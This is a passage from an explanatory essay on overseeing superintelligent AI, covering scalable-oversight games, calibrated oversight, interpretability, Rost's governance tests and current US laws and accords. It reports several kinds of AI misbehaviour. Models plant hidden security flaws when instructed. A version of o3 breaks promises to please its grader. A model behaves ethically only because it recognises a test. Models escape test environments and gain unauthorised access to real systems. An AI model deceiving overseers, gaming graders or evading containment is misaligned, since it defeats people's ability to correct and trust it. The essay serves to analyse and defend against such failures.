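Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing. More encouragingly, stronger debaters were no better at persuading a given judge, while stronger judges were more accurate. In Backdoor Code, stronger models did better mainly because their altered programs worked more often. Among programs that worked, flaws added by stronger models were no more likely to go unnoticed.

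These percentages should not be taken as the chance of controlling a real superintelligence. Engels and colleagues calculated them from lines fitted to the results, and the models deceived only because they were told to. A model that plays an escaping AI well in a story might be unable to escape from a real company. But the games do show that giving a weak overseer the job of checking doesn't guarantee success.

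### When a chain of overseers helps

Oversight could also work in stages. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to supervise a stronger one still. Each step is easier than supervising the strongest model directly, but every step has to succeed.

The theory in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* gives a simple formula if general ability raises skill in both roles equally. Let G be the difference in general rating between the first overseer and the final model, n the number of steps, and B the Guard's advantage in the game when the two sides have equal general ability. The chance of overall success is

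[1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − B)/400))]^n

For a gap of 800 points, the results are:

| Steps | Guard has a 400-point advantage | Neither side has an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

If the Guard has the easier job, a chain of four steps raises the chance of success from 9 to 33 per cent, but adding more steps eventually creates too many points where it can fail. If neither role is easier, a chain lowers the chance of success. So chains help only when checking is easier than evading the check.

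The formula also treats the steps as independent. In practice, if one overseer misses a mistake, the next may be likely to miss it too, especially if the same company trained both. And a model that passes its check becomes a trusted overseer, so a single mistake could corrupt every later step.

Even a high success rate may not be enough if people have to repeat the process for every new generation of AI. If each generation had a 10 per cent chance of escaping control permanently, the chance that people were still in control would fall below half after seven generations. With a 1 per cent chance, that would take 69 generations.

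### Choosing an acceptable rate of failure

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, accept that weak overseers will miss some harmful actions and try to control how often this happens. In their method, calibrated collective oversight, a strong agent proposes several actions and scores each for usefulness, U. One option is always a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers also score each action, and Δ measures how far their scores for it differ from their scores for the fallback. The program picks the action with the highest value of

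U − λ × Δ

The number λ sets how much the overseers' concerns count. After each action, the program changes it:

new λ = old λ + 0.3 × (loss − target)

The loss is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't. With a target of 5 per cent, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful action, so the long-run rate of harmful actions settles at no more than about one in 20. If harmful actions came more often than that, λ would keep rising until the program always chose the fallback.

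Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 programming problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each problem, with different amounts of effort. In about half the cases, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough solution. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each solution after seeing only four other files from the project. The least thorough solution was the fallback.

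| Method | Solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Oversight with a 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Oversight with a 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept flaws to the 5 per cent target, but the agent solved only half as many problems as it could without oversight. Performance suffered much less in a text adventure game where players could lie, steal or betray. With a 15 per cent target, the share of violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent and the agent earned about the same reward.

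The guarantee comes from the feedback and doesn't require the overseers to be nearly as capable as the agent. If they are bad at telling harmful actions from the fallback, the program will also reject a lot of useful work. But somebody has to find out afterwards whether each action was harmful. That was easy in the programming test because the researchers had planted the flaws. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method also needs a safe fallback and is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. A 5 per cent failure rate may be tolerable for minor software faults, but not for engineered viruses.

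### Can oversight keep up?

Better AI could also help people to develop better oversight. In October 2026, Li and colleagues used a mathematical model to show that this might not be enough, even if AI capability never grows explosively. Let A be capability, S the quality of oversight, and θ the share of AI research labour that goes to oversight instead of making AI more capable. In their example,

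dA/dt = A

dS/dt = θ × A / S

θ = 1 − 1/√A

Capability grows exponentially and never becomes infinite. More capable AI does more oversight research, but dividing by S means that each improvement in oversight makes the next one harder. If both quantities start at 1, the results are:

| Time | Capability | Oversight | Share of labour on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 148 | 16 | 92% |
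| 10 | 22,000 | 208 | 99% |

Oversight eventually receives almost all of the labour and improves about 200-fold, but it still falls far behind capability. In a related model, oversight gets a fixed share of labour while capability grows explosively. Whether oversight keeps up in the end usually depends on how much extra labour speeds up each kind of research and how quickly each gets harder, not on the size of the share. A larger share could still give people more time to act.

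Li and colleagues chose the numbers in their example to make a mathematical point, and nobody has measured them for real oversight research. Oversight may not need to grow in proportion to capability. Lean's kernel, for example, did not have to become thousands of times better to check proofs by much more capable systems. The model is more worrying for work that has no reliable checker, where overseers may need to understand much of what the system is doing.

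### Models that learn to please their grader

Developers also use checks to train models, which can give a model the goal of passing the check instead of doing the work. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. A model whose goal is a high score behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the right things.

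*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers used training because a model that read these claims in its instructions might suspect a test. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

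The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capability and included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 24 per cent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap widened from 16 to 78 percentage points.

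This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it thinks its grader wants. It doesn't show that the models in public use would behave the same way, because developers normally add safety training. In a separate test, training another model to cheat on its tasks raised the average effect of the grader's supposed preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

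Producing whatever the grader will accept is harmless when the grader is a sound proof checker such as Lean, because only a valid proof will pass. It becomes a serious problem when a person who can't fully judge the work does the grading, since a model can then get a high score for an answer that merely looks right. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may also do well on safety tests without being safe. More testing of the same kind would not solve this, because the model's answers would be aimed at passing those tests too.

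### Reading a model's internal activity

Overseers would depend less on such tests if they could see why a model acted as it did. They can read the reasoning that many models write out before answering, but this written reasoning may be becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

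Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model as it works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes how this helped test Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's usual safety tests, the rate of bad behaviour fell to zero, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical answer. Researchers identified a pattern in the numbers linked to recognising tests and subtracted it. This only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, but the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

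Evidence from inside a model can reveal a problem that ordinary tests miss, but it is much less useful for showing that there is no problem. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, as saying that a failure to find misalignment "tells us little". Researchers may have looked for the wrong pattern, or the model may represent its plans in a way their tools can't detect.

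Anthropic bases some of its monitoring on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops. Safeguards have also sometimes failed in practice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes to its containment and monitoring after models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

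### Rost's six tests

Political institutions face a similar problem when they give power to people who know more than those they govern. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. Citizens may not know what a judge knows, but with enough effort they could follow the judge's reasoning.

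Rost asks what would happen if a superintelligence had limited authority over one area, such as checking whether countries obey a treaty. Human institutions could override or dissolve it and would have to renew its mandate regularly. He also assumes that it tries to do its job, so any failures are not due to hostile intentions. He applies six tests:

| Test | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens understand and accept the reasons for its decisions? | Fails; needs new political theory |
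| Accountability | Can people see what it does, demand explanations and impose penalties? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people prevent it from interfering in their lives at will? | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government cannot? | Fails; better design might help |
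| Resilience | Would government keep working if it failed? | Fails; better design might help |

On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Better interpretability tools might solve the first problem but not the second. The system fails on non-domination even if it is kind, because people's freedom would depend on it staying kind. It fails on subsidiarity because its successes would tempt governments to give it more to do, particularly in a crisis. It fails on resilience because a single system is a single point of failure, though several systems that checked one another might reduce that risk.

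One could object that the result is built into the tests, since they come from democratic theory and the system is by definition beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. For example, central banks do well on accountability, while software that helps judges with sentencing does badly on legitimacy. This shows that the tests can distinguish between institutions, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because people run all of those institutions.

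It also doesn't follow that nobody can assess a system's decisions just because it is more capable than people. The Riemann proof is far beyond what anyone could read, yet people have good reasons to accept it. Rost allows for something like this when he suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can judge it by its results.

### How laypeople supervise experts

People already supervise experts by judging their results. Patients can't assess a surgeon's technique, but they can ask how many earlier patients recovered, get a second opinion, or sue if something goes wrong. Legislators who could not run a central bank can compare inflation with the bank's target, question its governor, and eventually appoint someone else. These checks are fairly independent, so a governor who explains decisions badly still has to answer questions and may still lose the job.

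Rost thinks these checks would stop being independent if the gap in ability were large enough, because all of them rely on overseers who can judge performance for themselves. The comparison with experts holds up better for some checks than for others.

A track record is useful when results are quick, visible and hard to fake. People can judge a central bank by inflation, for example, because the figures come out every month and the bank doesn't produce them. But Rost points out that a much more capable system could anticipate how people will measure its performance and influence those measurements. The tests on o3 give this worry some empirical support, since they show that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on what it believes its grader rewards.

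Second opinions help because different experts make different mistakes. If two doctors each miss a disease 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 1 per cent of the time. Two copies of the same AI model could easily miss the same cases, and then the second copy adds almost nothing. Models from different companies would be better, but they often learn from much the same text.

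Laypeople usually supervise experts with help from other experts. Surgeons sit on the boards that license surgeons, and economists advise the legislators who question central bankers. A superintelligence would have no human peers, so people would have to rely on other AI systems for this help. They would then need a reason to trust those systems, which brings back the problem of building a reliable chain of overseers.

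**Penalties.** The risk of losing their licences, incomes and reputations gives experts a reason to behave well. In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator to deal with a military crisis, and he resigned after 16 days, when the crisis was over. Rost attributes this to the people around him, who expected him to give up power and could make him suffer if he didn't. Developers can retrain a model or shut it down, but these penalties are reliable only if the model can't prevent them.

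People can also let a system advise without letting it decide. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the sentencing software COMPAS but not to let it determine a sentence. This works as long as the judge can still form an independent opinion. If a system were right far more often than the judges, they might start to approve whatever it recommended, and its advice would have the same effect as a decision.

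The comparison with experts is weakest for decisions made only once. Legislators can replace a central banker after two years of high inflation, and a hospital can dismiss a surgeon whose patients do badly. Nobody can build a track record for a decision that is both unprecedented and irreversible, such as whether to release an engineered organism into the wild.

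## What preparation does the possibility justify, and what has been done?

If people may be unable to judge a far more capable system once it exists, they have to do some of the preparation before anyone builds it. Writers on machine intelligence have drawn this conclusion since the 1950s but have never agreed on how much preparation to do or what it should cost.

### From Turing's switch to Good's docile machine

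Turing suggested a safeguard when he gave his warning in 1951. Wilks quotes him as saying that people might keep machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments" but would still feel "greatly humbled".

A switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that machines work so much faster than people that we may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished. He imagined a bottle factory that a computer runs for maximum output. The owner could go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsold bottles, before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

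The machine in this example doesn't need to be intelligent. But Wiener also knew of draughts programs that could beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of training, and he thought armies might use learning machines to decide when to launch weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because nobody would survive enough real wars to train it. If the games were scored wrongly, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country. Wiener concluded that people who can't interrupt a machine must be sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want.

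Good followed the same tradition when he made it a condition that the first ultraintelligent machine be "docile enough" to explain how to control it. He wrote in the first sentence of his paper, which Gizmodo quotes, that human survival depended on building the machine early. In 1998, however, he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by machines, as James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013).

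These warnings support an argument for preparing that has four premises: the probability of such machines is not negligible, they could do very great harm, some of the preparation has to be done before they exist, and the cost of preparing is acceptable.

### How good are the premises?

The first premise is modest, and the evidence supports it. In the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and her colleagues, between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Particular numbers deserve less trust. MIRI quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as calling 10 per cent within 20 years a reasonable figure, and also as saying that he thinks the risk is above 50 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count.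 Their objection is a good reason not to let a policy depend on the difference between 5 and 10 per cent, but it doesn't justify making no preparations, which in effect treats the probability as zero.

The second premise can justify too much, because even a one-in-a-billion chance seems to warrant almost any expense if the possible loss is large enough. Someone could also use the same reasoning to argue against delay, by claiming a one-in-a-billion chance that it will prevent AI from saving humanity from some other disaster. Good's first opinion was a version of this argument. The argument for preparing is more convincing when the probability is at least a few per cent and someone can describe how the harm would happen.

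Wiener's factory example supports the third premise, but only for machines that act too quickly to be stopped or that cause irreversible damage. Whether the fourth premise holds depends on which measure is proposed. Reporting accidents is a small burden on a developer, while stopping work on advanced AI could delay new medicines by years.

### A worked example

Suppose that there is a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous system within ten years, and that it would do 1,000 billion dollars of damage to a country that had not prepared. Preparation costs 20 billion dollars, takes three years and halves the damage. The expected costs, in billions, are

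do nothing: 0.10 × 1,000 = 100

prepare now: 20 + 0.10 × 500 = 70

The government could also wait for a clear warning and prepare only then. Let w be the chance that the warning comes at least three years ahead, if the system is coming at all, and assume that there are no false alarms:

wait: 0.10 × [w × (20 + 500) + (1 − w) × 1,000] = 100 − 48w

Preparing now is cheaper than waiting if w is below 62.5 per cent. With a more reliable warning, waiting is cheaper because the government will probably never have to spend the 20 billion.

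Early preparation can also be for the wrong kind of AI. In 1998 Bostrom expected researchers to copy how the brain learns, and safeguards designed for that sort of AI might not have suited language models. The last column of the table assumes that early preparation has an even chance of being useless and that a government that waits knows what it is facing.

| Chance that the warning comes in time | Wait | Prepare now | Prepare now, with an even chance that it is useless |
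|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57 | 70 | 95 |
| 50% | 76 | 70 | 95 |
| 10% | 95 | 70 | 95 |

Acting early is best when warnings are likely to come late and people know what to prepare. If they don't know what to prepare, waiting is better or about as good, even if the warning will probably come too late.

A government can often do better by starting with the slowest part. Suppose it spends 5 billion now on training inspectors and drafting laws. The rest would then take one year instead of three, which raises the chance of a timely warning from 50 to 80 per cent. It spends the other 15 billion only if the warning comes:

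5 + 0.10 × [0.80 × (15 + 500) + 0.20 × 1,000] ≈ 66

This is cheaper than either preparing fully now (70) or waiting (76).

The probability of danger matters too. Preparing fully now beats waiting only when the chance of a dangerous system is above about 8 per cent if w is 50 per cent, or above 29 per cent if w is 90 per cent. Two people who agree on the danger could therefore still disagree about what to do because they expect different amounts of warning.

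All these numbers are invented, but rapid progress is a reason to expect less warning. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a thousandfold during three years of preparation. A warning sign that seemed early when preparation began could be badly out of date by the time it ended.

### What can wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* largely to argue against an "all or nothing" view held by some people who expect superintelligence. These people think the only preparation that matters is alignment, or making sure that an AI system's goals are the ones people intend. They reason that if alignment fails, nothing else will help, and if it succeeds, people can ask the superintelligence to solve everything else.

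They agree that some problems can wait. If AI will soon be much better at finding drugs, a laboratory that searches by hand today only finds them earlier than the AI would have. They think nanotechnology can wait too, though they would like a few people to become experts in it now.

Other problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a small group that uses moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. Helping people who already have power is easier for AI than taking over alone, so this danger probably comes earlier than a takeover by AI. By the time a superintelligence existed, the group might control it too, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance.

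Sometimes the chance to deal with a problem comes well before the problem does. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now. The last major treaty on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years, so space rules that countries agree on soon could still apply if AI makes industry there possible. Even very good AI also can't make some work go much faster, because treaties take years to negotiate and politicians serve fixed terms.

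Agreements to share power are easiest while nobody knows who will have it. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them. Suppose that the value of a share rises with its square root, so that each extra portion is worth less than the one before:

guaranteed share: √0.2 ≈ 0.45

gamble: 0.2 × √1 = 0.20

The guarantee is worth more than twice as much as the gamble. But once one country has clearly won, it has no reason to offer the deal, or to keep one it already made unless the agreement included a way to enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that such a deal is possible in principle.

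Their practical suggestions are more ordinary. Civil servants who handle sensitive work often can't use the best AI models, so governments could change purchasing and security rules before they urgently need advice. They also propose agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, because otherwise each advance may seem too small to require a response.

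Such a sign is only useful if people agree on how to measure it. Anthropic's estimate of 26 per cent for its own research in August is already halfway to the threshold, but it relied on Claude's ratings. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want to help responsible people gain influence before superintelligence arrives. This is sensible in principle but hard to follow, because political opponents rarely agree about who is responsible.

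### Halting, slowing or adapting

MIRI expects today's methods to lead to human extinction, so it wants an international halt and has little faith in safeguards that a developer adds during development. A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Rost reports that the statement has more than 133,000 signatures.

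A ban on superintelligence leaves other AI alone, but nobody can be certain before training how capable a model will be. Regulators would probably have to limit something they can measure, such as the computation used in training. Suppose they set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, or one five-hundredth of the largest run that Epoch AI lists. A hundred GB200 chips at full speed could reach it in just over three weeks, so inspectors would need to keep track of fairly small groups of chips. The limit would also weaken with time. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result threefold each year,

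3^5.7 ≈ 500

and a developer could match that largest run without breaking the limit in less than six years. This is why some supporters of a halt also want to restrict research on algorithms.

These supporters acknowledge other drawbacks. People would lose some of the benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might reveal secrets, and some governments could misuse enforcement powers. But they think a race to build superintelligence would be worse. Whether that conclusion is reasonable or a very damaging mistake depends on whether one shares MIRI's view of the danger.

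Less drastic limits would apply only under certain conditions. Ord is mainly concerned with AI systems that build their successors. He warns that one misaligned system could deliberately corrupt every later one, and that larger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from moderately powerful systems. The possible restrictions he lists include close monitoring and human control, compulsory pauses at set capability levels, monthly speed limits, and bans on some methods. Companies could adopt these themselves, or governments could require them.

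By METR's latest measurements, the length of task that AI can complete grows about 21 per cent a month, doubling every 3.6 months. A speed limit of 10 per cent a month would lengthen the doubling time to just over seven months, close to the rate METR found for 2019 to 2025. But a developer could obey the limit on METR's tasks while its systems improved much faster at something METR doesn't test.

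Developers' own safety frameworks also tie safeguards to capability. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability in areas such as biology and hacking. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. This lets a company continue ordinary work and concentrate on the models that need most care. The framework's weakness is that the company sets the thresholds, runs many of the tests and makes the final decision. OpenAI can also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, so the framework may be weakest when competition is most intense.

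Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, society's ability to cope with whatever happens. Better computer security and earlier detection of new diseases would help against both criminals with ordinary software and a more advanced system. They warn that drastic measures based on the prospect of superintelligence could make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Restricting AI to a few trusted companies, for example, would concentrate power and let a single failure affect everyone.

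Of these programmes, resilience would waste the least effort if the danger never arose, because its measures have other benefits. But it relies on society surviving early failures and learning from them. MIRI expects that society would not survive the first serious failure, and if that is right, resilience would be far from enough. The choice between resilience and MIRI's approach depends more on whether one expects smaller accidents before a large one than on how much one values caution.

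### Does talk of superintelligence serve its builders?

In *The Politics of Superintelligence*, an essay published in the magazine *Noema* in December 2025, James O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the harm AI already does and serves the companies that build AI. If people believe superintelligence is coming whatever they do, they may stop asking whether anyone should build it and ask only which company they trust most.

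Events since then give him some support. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a value of more than two trillion dollars and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can also read such a warning as praise, because it implies that the product might be extremely powerful. In September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". Calling a chatbot that answers questions about passports a superintelligence flatters its maker and makes it harder to discuss machines that would deserve the name.

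But a company that offers shares to the public has to disclose serious risks, so the warning isn't necessarily a sales pitch. Many of the people most worried about superintelligence want to shut down the projects that O'Sullivan thinks they are promoting. MIRI's proposals would destroy much of the AI companies' value.

In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments on whether reading about existential risk from AI distracts people from its immediate harms. Among more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, those who read about existential risk became more worried about it, but no less worried about bias, misinformation and other immediate harms, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence against the claim that the public can worry about only one thing. The experiments don't show how legislators divide their time, and debating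 superintelligence leaves a parliament less time for immediate harms, such as software that unfairly rejects job applicants.

Some measures would help with both problems. For example, protecting employees who report that managers ignored a test result could expose a biased product or a dangerous one.

### What governments and companies have done

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the Trump administration began with an executive order in January 2025 that directed officials to end the previous government's measures on advanced AI, and a plan that July presented AI as a race, mainly against China.

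By September 2026 the mood had changed, after what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and it mentions future "laws or regulations" without proposing any. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on the same day the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Amodei signed for Anthropic but told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

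The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

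The promises are still voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

Three states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report safety concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety plans. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to a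 million dollars for a first violation.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. At the rate METR currently estimates, the length of task that AI can complete would grow 32-fold (five doublings) between the law's signing and the first audits.

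Rost notes that Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026. The debate shows that the idea has reached a national parliament, though it imposed no obligations.

Company commitments can also change without a public decision. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. This reportedly happened at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI denied the report, but the *Financial Times* did not withdraw it. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the team still existed and that specialists in cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all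 reported to the head of safety.

According to both accounts, senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for separate risks. This could work well, since a biologist may be better able to judge biological dangers. It could also mean that nobody below the head of safety considers how the risks combine, for example when a model good at hacking is also good at avoiding its monitors. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from a team's name whether it has enough staff or the authority to delay a release.

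### What triggers the rules

Most of these measures depend on who a developer is or what has already gone wrong, and few depend directly on what a system can do.

| Measure | Who has to act | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Dates on the calendar |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Size and incidents |
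| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | Size and incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers | Size, with yearly audits from 2028 |
| Company frameworks | The company itself | Capability, as the company judges it |

California's threshold of 10^26 operations measures the computation used in training, so better algorithms would weaken it, as they would a limit meant to enforce a halt. Revenue is an even less direct guide to capability. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, planned to build a superintelligence before selling any other product. A company that kept to such a plan could build one without ever earning the 500 million dollars in revenue that would require it to publish a safety plan.

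Thresholds based on revenue and computing have the advantage of being easy to check and hard to dispute, whereas two honest experts might disagree about whether a model can help someone make a weapon. California's law also takes capability into account indirectly, because a large developer's plan has to explain how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, though the developer chooses the threshold for that decision.

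Incident reports are written after something has gone wrong. They are useful for the moderately powerful systems that Ord hopes society can learn from, but much less useful if the first serious incident is irreversible.

None of the laws sets a standard for a system whose work people cannot evaluate. SB 53 comes closest, by requiring large developers to consider the danger that a model used inside the company might evade its overseers. It also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to escape their controls if this greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, but they can report only the deception they notice. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is more explicit about this difficulty. It recommends automatic monitoring of a model's written reasoning, and says that a model able to reason well in ways people can't monitor may need other safeguards, which researchers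 are still trying to develop.

The accord's auditors will have the same difficulty. They can check whether a company ran its tests, kept records and followed its own procedures. But to find out whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test, they would need methods that the companies' researchers do not yet consider reliable.
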